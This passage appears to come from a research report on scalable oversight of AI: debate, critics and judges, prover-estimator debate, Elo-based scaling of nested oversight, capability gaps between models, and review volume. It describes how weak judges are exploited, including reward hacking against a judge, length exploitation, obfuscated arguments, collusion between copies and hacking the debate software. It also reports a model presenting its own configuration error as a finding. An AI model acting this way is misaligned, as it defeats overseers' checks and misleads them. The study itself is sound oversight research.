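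The judges also used the critic differently. The first three treated its objection as a claim to check, for example by trying the input on which a program supposedly failed. The two that gained nothing often just summarised what the critic had said and checked less than they had without a critic. This behaviour, which is close to deference, did little harm to their scores, probably because these critics were no less accurate than the judges.

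In the three successful pairs, debate made the judge approve wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and hardly changed how often it rejected correct ones. If 10% of plans are bad and a reviewer rejects 10% of the good ones, raising the share of bad plans it catches from 60% to 70% lowers the share of bad plans among those approved from 4.7% to 3.6%. That improvement is useful but much smaller than a second independent reviewer could provide.

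The first critique produced nearly all of the benefit. Verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after the opening statements in 94–99% of cases. The managers might therefore ask for one critique of each plan and skip the rebuttals. This would take less work and give the proposer no chance to talk the judge out of a sound objection.

The rule about critics and judges is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs and two kinds of task, with different models on each. The critics were also trying to be right, and the successful judges scored within three points of their critics, so a judge that copied an honest critic would have done about as well. In the transcripts, these judges do appear to check what the critics said, but a critic with a reason to protect a bad plan would be a much harder test.

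### Why people gained and most models did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement of a pair in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy version, one copy defended either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions. Each judge chose a statement before and after the exchange.

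The human experiments produced 507 decisions. The researchers recruited non-experts and balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. 53 of 92 people answered correctly after debate, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The debate group also started with unusually low accuracy. When people are guessing, a group's accuracy tends to move back towards 50% when they guess again, which could account for part of the rise.

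For models with no instructions about what to believe, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, by far the smallest of the six, did no better than chance after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after a consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

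The researchers then told the models to adopt a correct or a mistaken general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. It made Claude Sonnet 4 more entrenched, lowering its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held a mistaken belief and raising it from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held a correct one. But the researchers had told the models both to answer from the given viewpoint and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so some models may have been role-playing rather than failing to see which side was right.

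The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate helped some models in some conditions. The models also ended up more accurate than the people in most of the uninstructed tests. They could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

Groups of human judges did better than individuals. Combining people's answers after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of three copies without that requirement, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

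Several differences could reconcile these findings with those of Elasky and colleagues, and the most important may be how the debaters got their positions. Elasky's critic said what it believed, so its agreement or disagreement was itself evidence. In the October experiment, one debater always defended the truth and the other a falsehood, whatever they believed, so the judge could learn only from the arguments. A weak reviewer in a joint decision would be in the same situation as the October judge if it couldn't tell which of two strong systems was honest.

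The tasks also differ in what the judge can check for itself. It can trace a program through a suspicious input or test a proposed rule on an example grid, but it can't check from a transcript whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. For that, it must rely on what it already knows or on which debater sounds more plausible.

Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not much weaker. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma was too far behind. The 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues fit this pattern, but the researchers call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. It also does not easily fit the human judges, who were presumably furthest from the debaters and still improved. Without an independent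 way to tell which gaps are too small or too large, the explanation can fit almost any result after the fact.

### Letting the debaters agree

If a weak judge has trouble deciding between two strong systems, the systems might settle their disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models look for the *crux* of their disagreement, the premise or step it depends on. After each exchange, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weak judge then gave the final answer.

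The researchers took difficult questions from three benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which the two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over all conditions, the results were:

| Procedure | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants argue separately | 57.0% |
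| The strong models try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better of the two strong models answers alone | 64.6% |

Since one of the two answers was always right, a judge picking at random would score 50%. The debates therefore barely helped these judges decide which one was right. Collaboration did better than debate, but on average slightly worse than following the better model.

Collaboration works by moving the decision from the judge to the strong models. The strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the weak judge adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. It would presumably have adopted a wrong consensus just as readily. Jiang and colleagues assume that the strong models are honest, and they acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if one of them is dishonest. Their method could help a company get better answers from systems it trusts,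 but it removes the conflict that makes debate useful for checking systems the company doesn't trust.

Even among honest models, the result depended on which two were paired. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67.6% together, slightly above the better of the two alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.5% together, well below Claude Sonnet 4's 64.4% alone, partly because GPT-4o changed its answer so readily, whether its original answer was right or wrong. In tests with this second pair, collaboration beat debate only for the weakest judges. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, probably because the disagreement gave them useful information.

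### Misleading a weak judge

A judge that can check a few facts can make more mistakes than one that can check none. In one set of debates about fictional worlds, an honest debater faced a dishonest one. The judge could ask a limited number of questions of a fact checker that had a full description of the world. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters chose the dishonest side in 1.9% of debates when it could ask no questions and in 9.4% when it could ask two. It made no mistakes when it could ask twenty, though this was tested on a smaller set of debates. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, allowing two questions raised the error rate from 18.6% to 26.1%.

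The smaller judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusting that side. The larger judge's errors more often came from checking an honest statement that the fact checker mistakenly rejected. A reviewer of the access-control plan could make the smaller judge's mistake by confirming the plan's figures for login times and taking them as a sign that the inventory is complete.

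Debaters can also learn a judge's weaknesses during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

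The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Staying near the peak may matter more than reaching a higher one, because without the true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

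This worked only because the researchers limited the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long replies. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the proposer answer the critic made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing to the verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

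### Flaws that neither side can find

The debate about counting primes works because the opponent knows which half of the range is wrong. Suppose the question is instead whether one enormous number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest debater says it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

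A quick test called Miller–Rabin shows both debaters that the number has factors, so at least one of the ten claims is false. The test doesn't locate the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The honest debater therefore has to guess which range to challenge. It will probably choose one without a factor, and the judge will then find that the dishonest debater was right about that range. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but many questions may have no such test.

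Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020), after encountering it in tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could locate the error. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to the problem.

One response is to require the whole argument in a form the judge could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that an honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters therefore break an argument into parts and examine only some of them, so a dishonest debater can hide a flaw.

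Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side need not find the flaw:

1. The *prover* gives an answer and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim down further, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

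The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error, and gains more if the error is larger. The score in each round depends on how far the estimator's earlier figure for a claim is from what its new figures for the parts imply. In the last round, it depends on how far the estimator's figure is from the human's verdict.

Suppose there are ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says each is 90% likely to be true. If the prover picks a claim and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average the prover gains nothing, because it can't locate the false claim, and the estimator only has to express reasonable doubt.

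This method also makes it harder to win with an honest argument, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every part. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows whether each part is true and its argument is *stable*. Stability limits how much small doubts can add up. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

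In the researchers' example, the claim is that most published studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so a doubt of 1/4 about each of them is enough to change the conclusion, and ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, if one step fails and is equally likely to be any of them, the doubt about each is only 1/10, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

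The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the breakdown. At depth three, this is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for a claim of the second kind. The smaller the reward, the more training debates it takes to detect that honesty is rewarded.

The case for the access-control plan resembles the chain, since one omitted server can ruin it. The prover might lose even if the inventory were complete, and the managers would then reject a good plan. The prover could do better with a sturdier argument, for instance by proposing to keep the old login system running until every server has switched over. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such false alarms for the sake of safety, because an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover when the argument is unstable.

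The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it would require knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The proof also allows the estimator roughly eight times as much computation for each additional claim per round, so each breakdown must have only a few parts. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular case. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

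### The need for a strong opponent

Debate requires less ability from the judge but more from the opponent. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. The data centre's three weaker systems could perhaps judge a debate about the access-control plan, but none of them could replace the critic.

The easiest way to match the debaters is to use two copies of one model. Elasky and colleagues did this with models that solved 60–74% of problems alone and scored 76–91% when judging solutions. A copy can therefore catch many of the proposer's honest mistakes, but not those from a blind spot they share.

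The opponent must also want to win. A reward for winning gives it a reason to expose the proposer only if both systems care about that reward and cannot get it another way. Irving and colleagues mention that a capable debater could hack the debate software so that both sides always win. Two copies of an untrustworthy system might also prefer to help each other, and they meet several of Drexler's conditions for collusion.

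Kenton, Janzer and colleagues offer some evidence that rewards can make a reluctant system cooperate. They gave their model instructions meant to make it misbehave, but training still improved its accuracy, and did so more with a critic than without one. However, such instructions are a poor substitute for aims that a system has acquired in training and may hide.

A critic from another developer would be less likely to share the proposer's blind spots or aims. By Elasky and colleagues' rule, the critic has to be better than the judge at spotting the proposer's errors. A system somewhat less capable than the proposer could meet that condition, although the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap between them widens. If no other developer has a system close enough, the managers' only strong critic is a copy of the system they want to check.

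## How a check's success depends on the capability gap

Whether another developer's system is close enough in capability to act as a critic or reviewer depends on how fast a check weakens as the capability gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game in which a weaker system tries to stop a stronger one, and estimates from many such games how often the weaker side wins at a given gap.

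### From a gap to a success rate

The estimate uses *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each of them wins. If the reviewer has rating R and the proposer has rating P, the reviewer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400)).

Every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger side's odds of winning by ten. The weaker side therefore wins 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 24% at 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. The decline is smooth, so two systems don't stop being rough equals at any particular gap. How small the gap has to be depends on how many failures the managers can accept.

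R and P must be ratings at the task itself, because a gap in general ability can be much larger or smaller than the gap at one task. A professor knows far more than a ten-year-old, but the two are equally good at noughts and crosses, because both can force a draw.

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a task follows general ability along a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a system can't do the task at all, and becoming slightly more capable doesn't help. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, its task rating rises in a straight line:

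task rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁).

Here g is the system's general rating, E₁ is the task rating of a system that can't do the task, and the slope α is the number of task points gained for each point of general ability. Above g₂ the curve is flat again, because the system already does the task as well as anyone could.

The researchers tested this curve on a game in which two players take turns counting towards 21. Each player adds between one and four to the count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who can stop at 6, 11 and 16 will win, so once a model has worked this out, more intelligence cannot improve its play. They asked language models to write programs for the game and had the programs play one another. As expected, the ratings were flat, then rose, then flattened again, although some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern well.

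Each task has one curve for the proposer's role and another for the reviewer's, and their slopes can differ. Suppose the proposer's slope is 1, the reviewer's is 0.5, and the two are evenly matched at the task today. If each new generation of models adds 100 points of general ability on both sides, the general gap stays the same, but the task gap grows by 50 points. After four generations, the task gap is 200 points and the reviewer's success rate has dropped from 50% to 24%. Replacing the reviewers whenever the company replaces the proposer would not prevent this.

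The flat part at the top can help the reviewer. Once the proposer reaches it, more general ability gives it no further advantage at that task, so the check need not weaken as the general gap widens.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues used 14 language models, most of which played all four of their games. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly their enemy. In Debate, a judge decides between two systems arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer inspects a program in which another model has hidden a flaw. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping, and a third model narrates what happens.

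| Game | Reviewer's task rating as its general ability rises | Opponent's task rating as its general ability rises | Reviewer's success at a general gap of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat, but starts higher | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages are predictions for a chain of reviewers, not a single review. Each reviewer is slightly weaker than the next, and the chain has whatever number of steps works best. Since that number can be one, a direct check across the same gap would do no better under the same model.

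Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games, but the rates aren't directly comparable because a judge that tosses a coin is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. If a judge is right 51.7% of the time on good and bad plans alike, its approval barely changes the odds that a plan is good, multiplying them by only 1.07.

The slopes are more encouraging in Debate and Wargames, where more capable opponents did hardly any better. A reviewer's success there depended mainly on its own ability rather than on how far it was behind its opponent. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, more capable opponents won more often, while more capable reviewers did only slightly better.

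More capable opponents won more often, but this is less alarming than it looks because the increase came from more of their hidden flaws working at all. Once a flaw worked, reviewers were no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that judges missed honest mistakes more often as the solvers improved. Inserting a flaw on purpose differs from making a subtle mistake by accident, so a single measure of the capability gap may not predict detection of both.

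These ratings also don't account for false alarms. The reviewer wins a game of Backdoor Code if it flags the flawed program or its opponent fails to produce a working flaw. A reviewer that flagged every program would win every game, but it would be useless in the data centre, where most plans are good.

### A chain of reviewers

Engels and colleagues call their multi-step scheme *nested scalable oversight*. A weak system that people trust oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the system people are worried about. In the data centre, the weakest reviewer would check the second, the second would check the third, and the third would check the proposer.

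One alert reviewer with a veto can stop a bad plan, but a chain of reviewers works only if every step succeeds, because a reviewer that has evaded its own overseer can't be trusted to check the next system.

To see how the number of steps matters, suppose both slopes are 1. Let G be the general gap between the first reviewer and the proposer, and let b be the number of points by which the task favours the reviewer when both sides have the same general ability. With n equal steps, the task gap at each step is G/n − b, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

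[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − b)/400))]ⁿ.

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates another chance to fail. The table shows how this works out in three cases.

| Steps | Gap of 400, task favours neither side | Gap of 400, task favours the reviewer by 400 | Gap of 800, task favours the reviewer by 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 33% |
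| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 27% |

When the task favours neither side, a 200-point step succeeds 24% of the time, so two such steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case.

When the task favours the reviewer by 400 points, a direct check succeeds half the time because this advantage cancels the capability gap. With two steps, the reviewer is 200 points ahead at each, so it succeeds at each step 76% of the time and at both 58% of the time. With four steps, it succeeds at each step 85% of the time but at all four only 52% of the time.

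Longer chains help more when the gap is wide. At a gap of 800 points, a four-step chain raises the success rate from 9% to 33%. That is still lower than the rate for a direct check at a gap of 400 points, so a chain offsets only part of the drop caused by the wider gap.

Much of the risk comes from having to establish that the systems in the middle of the chain are trustworthy. Suppose the data centre's four systems are evenly spaced across a gap of 400 points and the task favours neither side. A chain through all of them succeeds 3% of the time. If the managers already have good reason to trust the third reviewer, for example because it is an older model that people have studied closely, they could start the chain there. That would leave a gap of 133 points and raise the success rate to 32%.

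Even a reviewer with a large advantage will eventually fail if it has to repeat a check enough times. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which people repeat the same risky step and one failure means permanent loss of control. If each check fails with probability p, the chance that k checks all succeed is (1 − p)ᵏ. A reviewer that is 800 points better than its opponent at the task fails about 1% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure in 70 checks is about one half.

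### How far the figures can be trusted

The widest gap in the experiments was 274 points, between a version of GPT-4o with an Arena rating of 1377 and Llama 3.2 3B with 1103. The researchers obtained the figures for a gap of 400 by extending their fitted lines beyond the data and assuming that the lines do not flatten out. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models won little more than half their games against the weakest reviewers, so the predicted 10% success rate for reviewers is much worse than anything the researchers observed between those models.

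The experiments took place between February and April 2025, so the models are old, and the games are very simple. The models played hostile roles on instruction, and the hidden flaws were simpler than those in real attacks. Debate used only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set the judges' rating hardly rose with ability. Chat ratings partly measure which answers people like rather than ability. The calculation for a chain treats the steps as independent, although a weakness that several reviewers share could make all of them fail together.

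The general lesson about slopes is more reliable than the percentages. A company could measure its own slopes by having several reviewers check several proposers on the kind of task it cares about. If its reviewers stop 50% of one proposer's bad plans and 36% of the next version's, the new version has gained about 100 points on the reviewers at that task, whatever its benchmark scores are.

### How large the gaps are now

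The most capable public models are close in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month. A company can therefore choose a proposer and reviewers from three competing developers without a very wide gap on this index.

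These points are not Elo points, and nobody has worked out what a difference of five or eight means for a reviewer's success. Epoch AI does calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put this at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages measure confidence in the ranking, not the size of the gap, so they can be high even when the gap is small.

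A model's overall score can also be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met that standard, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

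In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 the same average of 65% in an earlier round, although GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly more capable by the index. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be serious in a reviewer. In a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

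Two systems' ranking can reverse from one field to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, before Epoch AI revised its scores. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If Fable 5.1 had proposed the new access-control software and GPT-6 Astra had reviewed it, the reviewer would have been stronger overall but weaker at the task.

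The gap is wider if the managers want reviewers that they can run on their own machines, without depending on the proposer's developer or one of its rivals. This requires an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A reviewer's lag grows by one day for each day it stays in service, even though the model itself gets no worse.

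Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task models can complete to estimate that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by 4.4 months. It calculates that the closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. At that ratio, if the proposer can do work that takes a person 12 hours, an open-weight reviewer could do about seven hours' worth. The reviewer might still be able to check the longer task, because checking may be easier than doing the work.

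The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters for a plan about access to servers. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models on 4 December. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) reports that an internal model scores 186.3 on an index that Anthropic uses, while Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. The index's scale differs from Epoch AI's, but Lifland compares the difference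 in scores to the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. OpenAI's data also include an unreleased model from November.

A laboratory that used such a model as its proposer could still choose a reviewer from its own recent models. An outside organisation would have to use public models, and an open-weight reviewer would be less capable still. The widest gaps may therefore be inside the laboratories, where outsiders can't measure them.

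Laboratories could also limit the gap by holding back the proposer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly at the task that one of them has to check.

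## Speed and volume of proposals

A reviewer can fail by never getting to a proposal, as well as by losing an argument or overlooking a flaw. Suppose the data centre's proposer used to submit 100 plans a day and now submits 1,000. The reviewers read each plan as carefully as before, but they still have time for only 100.

### What happens to unread plans

If the reviewers choose at random which plans to read and the rest pass unread, then

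share of bad plans stopped = share of plans examined × detection rate.

When 100 plans arrive each day, the reviewers can check them all, and with a detection rate of 60% they stop 60% of the bad ones. When 1,000 arrive, they can check only 10%, so they stop 6% of the bad ones. If one plan in ten is bad, the number of bad plans that take effect each day rises from 4 to 94.

Approval also becomes weaker evidence that a plan is good. If the reviewers reject 10% of the good plans they read and approve 40% of the bad ones, an approval multiplied the odds that a plan was good by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, when they read every plan. Now that most plans pass unread, the factor is 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. The managers could recover some of the lost information by recording which plans a reviewer read.

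If the company instead refuses unread plans, a bad plan takes effect only when a reviewer reads it and misses the flaw, which happens 4% of the time (10% × 40%). The same reviewers, reading the same 100 plans, then stop 96% of bad plans instead of 6%.

However, only 9% of good plans take effect. If unreviewed plans stay in the queue, it grows by 900 a day. After 30 days it holds 27,000 plans, and a new one has to wait 270 days. Few companies would tolerate this for long, and managers might press the reviewers to go faster. Approving plans without reading them has the same effect as the lenient rule, although the records still show an approval for every plan.

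The reviewers could also skim every plan. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes with known bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of the bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. If there are 1,000 plans, a budget that covers a quick review of each would pay for only 43 thorough reviews. If unread plans are approved, the quick reviews would stop about 36% of bad plans and the thorough ones only 2.5%. If unread plans are refused, the quick reviews would let through about 64% of bad plans and the thorough ones less than 2%.

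### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They treat the capacity for oversight separately, because an organisation may have the staff and tools to check its work and still not do so, out of negligence or to save money.

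Chan and colleagues discuss AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. Automation could widen the gap, since faster systems produce more work to check and people who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge they need to check it. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly in ways human workers would not accept, and may come to make fewer errors than people. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the gap directly by comparing how often AI-produced work is defective at different levels of oversight.

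Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes written with AI, and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use. Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention, since longer code does not always need more comments.

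Human review was rarest for the accounts that submitted the most. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts with at least 300 accepted changes in a quarter, compared with about half in early 2024. Part of that drop reflects a change in the mix of projects. Among projects that were active throughout, the median was 40%.

Each AI-written change may also need more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

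### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of this pressure is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
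| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total more than tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept making about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern is what one would expect if people had a fixed capacity for close review.

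One result for the company was longer delays. The slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to decision before volume rose, and at least 114 hours at the peak. The wait for the slowest tenth of all the company's changes later fell because more changes skipped this kind of review, not because reviewers got faster.

The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines. In Yang and colleagues' bug tests, AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger changes. Higher output can therefore reduce the share of bugs that reviewers catch, as well as the share of changes that anyone examines.

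Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, since reversals don't capture unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The company's label for AI-written changes may also have been skewed towards safer ones.

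A stable reversal rate is also weak evidence of how well review works, because it depends on how many bad changes developers submit. Suppose 10% of submitted changes were once bad and review stopped 60% of them, so the bad changes that got through made up 4% of all submissions. If better tools cut the share of bad changes to 4.3%, that figure would still be 4% even if review stopped only 6% of them. The new AI reviewers may have caught as large a share of bad changes as the people they replaced, or developers may have submitted fewer bad changes. To find out which, the company would have to plant known bugs and count how many its reviewers found.

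### Copying the reviewer

A company can run as many copies of an AI reviewer as it can pay for, which it cannot do with its best human reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that groups of AI agents that must agree before a change goes through can replace human inspection. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's case for automated review, which is that AI already writes more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that AI reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive, though these reactions don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

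OpenAI has extended the idea from code to actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether a coding agent may step outside its restricted environment. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it sees. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the review is a good check on an agent that seldom errs or a formality.

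In public projects, AI review is fast but covers a minority of AI-written work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million changes written by AI agents and found an AI review for 8.8% of them, usually posted within minutes. In most of these cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. The study could not determine whether the reviews were correct. In popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written changes, although someone may have looked without leaving a comment. Of the changes with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents.

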